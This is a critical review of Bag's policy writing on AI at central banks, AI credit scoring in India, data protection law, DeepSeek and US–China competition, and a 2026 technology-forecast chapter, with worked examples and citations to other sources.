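In *AI and central banks*, Bag (2024) argues that central banks should use AI for research and for supervising banks, but keep human judgement over interest rates and the money supply. He thinks most already do roughly this.

The Reserve Bank of India combines traditional forecasting with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following pre-written rules. It tracks inflation through online food prices, studies media coverage to assess how well it communicates its announcements, and uses language software to sort audit reports. The US Federal Reserve has set up a programme to test AI on data from payments and from its annual stress tests of banks.

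His most detailed example is Athena, a tool that lets the European Central Bank's supervisors search more than five million documents. It sorts them by topic, picks out the names of supervised banks and classifies passages as positive or negative in tone. The ECB insists on keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. Supervisors interpret Athena's results and give feedback on them.

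Bag calls this approach judicious, but he doesn't ask how much the human can catch. Human review is much better at catching false alarms than omissions. Suppose a supervisor is worried about a bank's property loans and Athena finds 40 passages. If ten of them are irrelevant, she will notice when she reads them. If Athena misses the one document that shows the bank is in trouble, she will probably never know, because nobody can read five million documents to check.

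The line he draws between research and decisions is also less clear than he suggests. He describes AI in research as "relatively uncontroversial" and AI in setting interest rates as much more contentious. But if a model misreads online food prices and puts inflation at 4% when it is really 5%, that error may lead the committee to leave rates too low, even though people make the decision.

He is more persuasive when he argues that central banks shouldn't rush to adopt AI. They don't gain an edge over each other by adopting it first, he says, and their economies and regulations differ, so he calls rushing "frankly, not prudent". But he doesn't weigh the risk of waiting. He reports that Brazil's central bank worries about AI and financial fraud, and a supervisor that understands AI less well than the fraudsters do will struggle to stop them.

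The article includes no case in which AI damaged a central bank's work, and Bag accepts that the risks are hard to quantify. Some of the risks also apply more to other institutions. His most concrete example of bias is a model that learns from past lending to favour wealthier applicants or avoid certain neighbourhoods. That is a serious problem for commercial lenders, but central banks don't usually lend to individuals.

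One Indian project he describes, a pilot of "confidential computing rooms" for training AI models, could reduce the privacy risk. Encryption normally protects data while a computer stores or sends it, but the computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing does this work inside a protected part of the hardware, so that even the machine's operator can't read the data. Several banks could use such a room to train a fraud detector on their combined records without seeing each other's data. The pilot was part of a data-sharing framework that had grown to 415 entities, including banks and fintech firms.

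The secure room protects data during training, but not necessarily once the model is finished. Bag warns that AI systems can retain and reveal sensitive data from their training. A secure room doesn't prevent this or correct bias in the records.

In December 2024, four months after his article, the RBI announced an eight-member committee to recommend a framework for responsible and ethical AI in the financial sector, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2025*. That fits his call for strong regulation and oversight, but his article offers such a committee very few specific rules. It doesn't say which decisions should need a person's approval or who should be responsible for a model's mistakes.

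### Lending to someone with no credit history

About 480 million Indians, half of adults under 65, have no credit score, according to a TransUnion CIBIL study cited in Outlook Money's *How Banks Assess Your Credit Risk Without A Credit Score*. A score depends on past borrowing, so people who have never borrowed can't get one, however careful they are with money.

In *AI and credit scoring*, which ORF published in May 2024, Bag argues that alternative data could help people get loans. Alternative data is information from outside a person's credit history, such as utility payments, online purchases, social media activity or phone use. AI can search this data for patterns that distinguish people who repay from people who don't.

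Suppose a delivery rider wants to borrow 20,000 rupees for six months to repair her scooter. A traditional lender turns her down because she has never had a loan or a credit card. A fintech lender asks for her phone and payment records instead. It uses a model to compare them with earlier borrowers' records and finds that 6% of people with similar records defaulted.

Suppose the lender would earn 2,000 rupees in interest if she repays and lose 15,000 on average if she defaults. At a 6% risk of default, it would expect to make about 980 rupees before running costs. It would break even at a risk of about 12%. So the lender approves a loan that the old system would have refused.

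All of this depends on the 6% being right. If the true figure is 15%, the lender loses money and many of its customers end up with debts they can't repay. Bag gives no default rates, so his article can't show whether AI scoring is accurate enough to help people like her. He says only that there is "some evidence" that digital footprints improve access to credit.

Better evidence was available. In *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring*, Alok, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) used data from a large fintech lender to test whether the apps on borrowers' phones, their social connections and their call logs could predict repayment. They found that this information could substitute for a traditional credit score. The finding supports Bag's main argument, although one lender's customers may differ from the people whom every lender turns away.

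The same model could also reject the rider. Perhaps it puts her risk at 14% because she has changed her phone number three times. Bag calls hard-to-interpret models "black boxes" and worries that lenders won't be able to explain their decisions. If the lender doesn't know that the phone numbers were the reason, the rider can't respond that thieves stole her phone twice.

He suggests a person might need to assess such cases. A loan officer could ask her about the phone numbers, but if the officer's time costs 500 rupees, the review would use up about half the lender's expected profit on an approved loan. AI makes small loans possible partly by removing that cost. A sensible compromise would be to review only rejected applicants who were close to the cut-off, though Bag doesn't discuss how to choose which cases a person should review.

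Bias can enter through the records the lender uses to train its model. If few women received loans in the past, the model has little data on how women repay. *Cracking the Credit Code*, a May 2026 report from IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, describes the new scoring models as promising but warns that the benefits are uneven, and it raises concerns about groups including women and informal workers. So Bag is right to worry about bias. He recommends regular testing, but a lender could do a more specific check by comparing approval and default rates between groups.

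He asks why people should have to disclose private information to get credit, and whether development should take priority over privacy. He leaves both questions open and turns to the benefits of financial inclusion. He understates the problem. The rider can't get the loan without sharing her records, so her consent is not entirely free. Her call log also contains information about friends and relatives who never agreed to share it.

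He does mention the less intrusive option of judging people mainly on how they pay utility bills and existing loans, but notes that these models often detect a likely default late. The rider may miss an electricity payment only after she has run out of money.

His suggestion that blockchain might make AI scoring more transparent is weak. A blockchain could keep a record of what data a lender used and make it difficult to alter, but it couldn't show why the model turned that data into a rejection. It could also make privacy worse, because people may later want their personal information deleted from a record that nobody can change.

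Bag reports that Shaktikanta Das, then the RBI's governor, had told lenders not to rely too heavily on preset algorithms and to keep testing and updating them. Bag's own position is very similar. He returned to the subject in September 2024 with *Beyond credit scores*.

### The data protection act

In December 2024 Bag published an article on AI-driven fintech and India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act. India had passed the act in August 2023, but it wasn't yet in operation when the article appeared. According to Chambers, the government brought the necessary rules into effect on 13 November 2025. The act covers all digital personal data, whatever the technology or industry, so it applies to a delivery rider's phone records.

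In August 2026, while companies still had time to comply, the top civil servant at India's technology ministry told startups that the government would not extend the deadlines. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that startups at the meeting raised concerns about "consent fatigue", data they had already collected, and the use of personal data to train AI models. The last concern matters a great deal for credit scoring, because a lender needs the rider's records to judge her application but would also like to keep them to train its next model.

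### DeepSeek and the US–China race

Bag and Patil wrote about DeepSeek twice in early 2025, in an article that ORF published on 12 February and in their opinion piece for the Deccan Herald. The two pieces may share much of their text. In January, DeepSeek had released R1, an AI model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower reported cost.

In the newspaper article, they argue that US export controls backfired. Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips to slow its progress in AI, but Chinese companies learned to do more with the chips they had. *DeepSeek's Release of an Open-Weight Frontier AI Model*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports part of this argument, finding that limits on computing power probably encouraged some of DeepSeek's innovations.

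That doesn't show the controls failed. DeepSeek might have made even faster progress with unlimited chips, a possibility Patil and Bag don't consider. According to the Takshashila Institution's *The Logic of US-China AI Competition* (2026), a US congressional committee found that DeepSeek also had extensive technical assistance from the American chipmaker Nvidia.

In late 2026 China was still close behind the United States in AI. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. But Epoch AI estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

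Patil and Bag give India inconsistent advice. They say that comparing India with the US or China "misses the point" and that it shouldn't chase parity, which suggests concentrating on using AI well. But they also say that if a little-known Chinese firm could build a world-class model quickly and cheaply, only "inertia" stops India from doing so, and that India must match China's investment and willingness to experiment. That suggests spending heavily to build AI.

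DeepSeek's success also cost more than it appeared to. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* explains that the company's published training cost covered only a small part of its spending, and that 10,000 of its older Nvidia chips alone would have cost nearly $80 million. It concludes that it is unfair to compare that training cost with everything American companies spend on chips and data centres. An Indian startup would have to pay for the chips too. ORF Middle East has since described the Global South's shortage of capital for AI as "structural, not transitional", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only inertia holds India back.

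Patil and Bag's argument about demand is stronger. They cite the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use can increase its total consumption. If the price of an AI query fell by 90% and people made 20 times as many queries, total spending would double. Patil and Bag thought India's size could make it a major centre of AI use, and it has become one. India is now OpenAI's second-largest market, with around 100 million users, according to ORF Middle East. Such wide use also weakens their description of Western models as "luxury goods" in poorer countries.

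They hoped that cheaper Chinese models would make AI available to countries that had been unable to afford it. Two of Bag's ORF colleagues, Nandi and Balasubramani (2025), are less optimistic, and argue in *DeepSeek and Global AI Innovation* that DeepSeek's rise is reinforcing new forms of dependency. Both views can be right, because a country can gain access to a cheap model and still depend on the foreign company that makes it.

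### "Brave New World"

*Brave New World*, the five-author technology chapter in the quarterly edited by Stirling and Karacsony, makes forecasts for 2026. It forecasts that attention in AI will move from safety and regulation towards practical uses. It also forecasts that governance will remain divided, with the US favouring light regulation, the European Union stricter, risk-based rules, and India an approach built on trust and "responsible innovation". The chapter calls for countries to agree on a set of basic values, even if each applies them differently, and acknowledges that most international agreements on AI aren't binding.

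The paper gives a reasonable account of the politics, but some of its evidence is old. It says AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, a figure from a 2017 PwC study that predates modern chatbots. It gives the market for military AI as $16.3 billion in 2026, "having grown" by 14.5% a year since 2019, but this is a forecast from a June 2019 article. It also says the EU's AI Act enters into force in August 2026, but it entered into force in August 2024.

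The AI risks they expected to grow most were disinformation, including fraud with faked voices and videos, and energy use. They mention AI safety only in passing. Neither the chapter nor Bag's articles on central banks, credit scoring and DeepSeek discuss AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. His views on both are unknown. His objection to AI running monetary policy concerns which decisions people should hand over, not whether they could take them back.

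The section on quantum computing is more careful. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are prone to frequent errors, and Bag and his co-authors describe a shift from adding more qubits to correcting those errors. They expected the first benefits to come from combining quantum and ordinary computers, in fields such as chemistry. They also warn that powerful quantum machines could break current encryption, and expected more countries to adopt encryption designed to resist them. In 2025, Britain and Canada had already published plans to do so.

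The authors say India has good software and algorithm designers but lacks manufacturing and testing facilities. An Indian startup planned to release a 64-qubit processor commercially in 2026, but American and Chinese export controls make some components hard to obtain. The authors expect countries in the Global South to respond by investing in local production and working together. They give supply problems more weight here than Bag and Patil did when they blamed inertia for India's position in AI.

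The section on digital currencies, Bag's usual subject, predicts that central bank digital currencies will become more common in everyday payments and government subsidies.

The chapter's least successful forecast is in its nanotechnology section, which says, without citing a source, that the AI boom "appears to be slowing marginally" and that the technology behind chatbots may be near its limits. Progress continued through 2026. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's combined index of AI benchmarks and beaten the earlier trend.

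They use the supposed slowdown to argue for spintronics, which stores and processes information using the spin of electrons as well as their electric charge. They expected 2026 to bring advanced prototypes of spintronic AI systems that would use data far more efficiently than today's chips, but again cite no source. The case for research doesn't depend on a slowdown, because chips that use less energy become more valuable if AI keeps growing.
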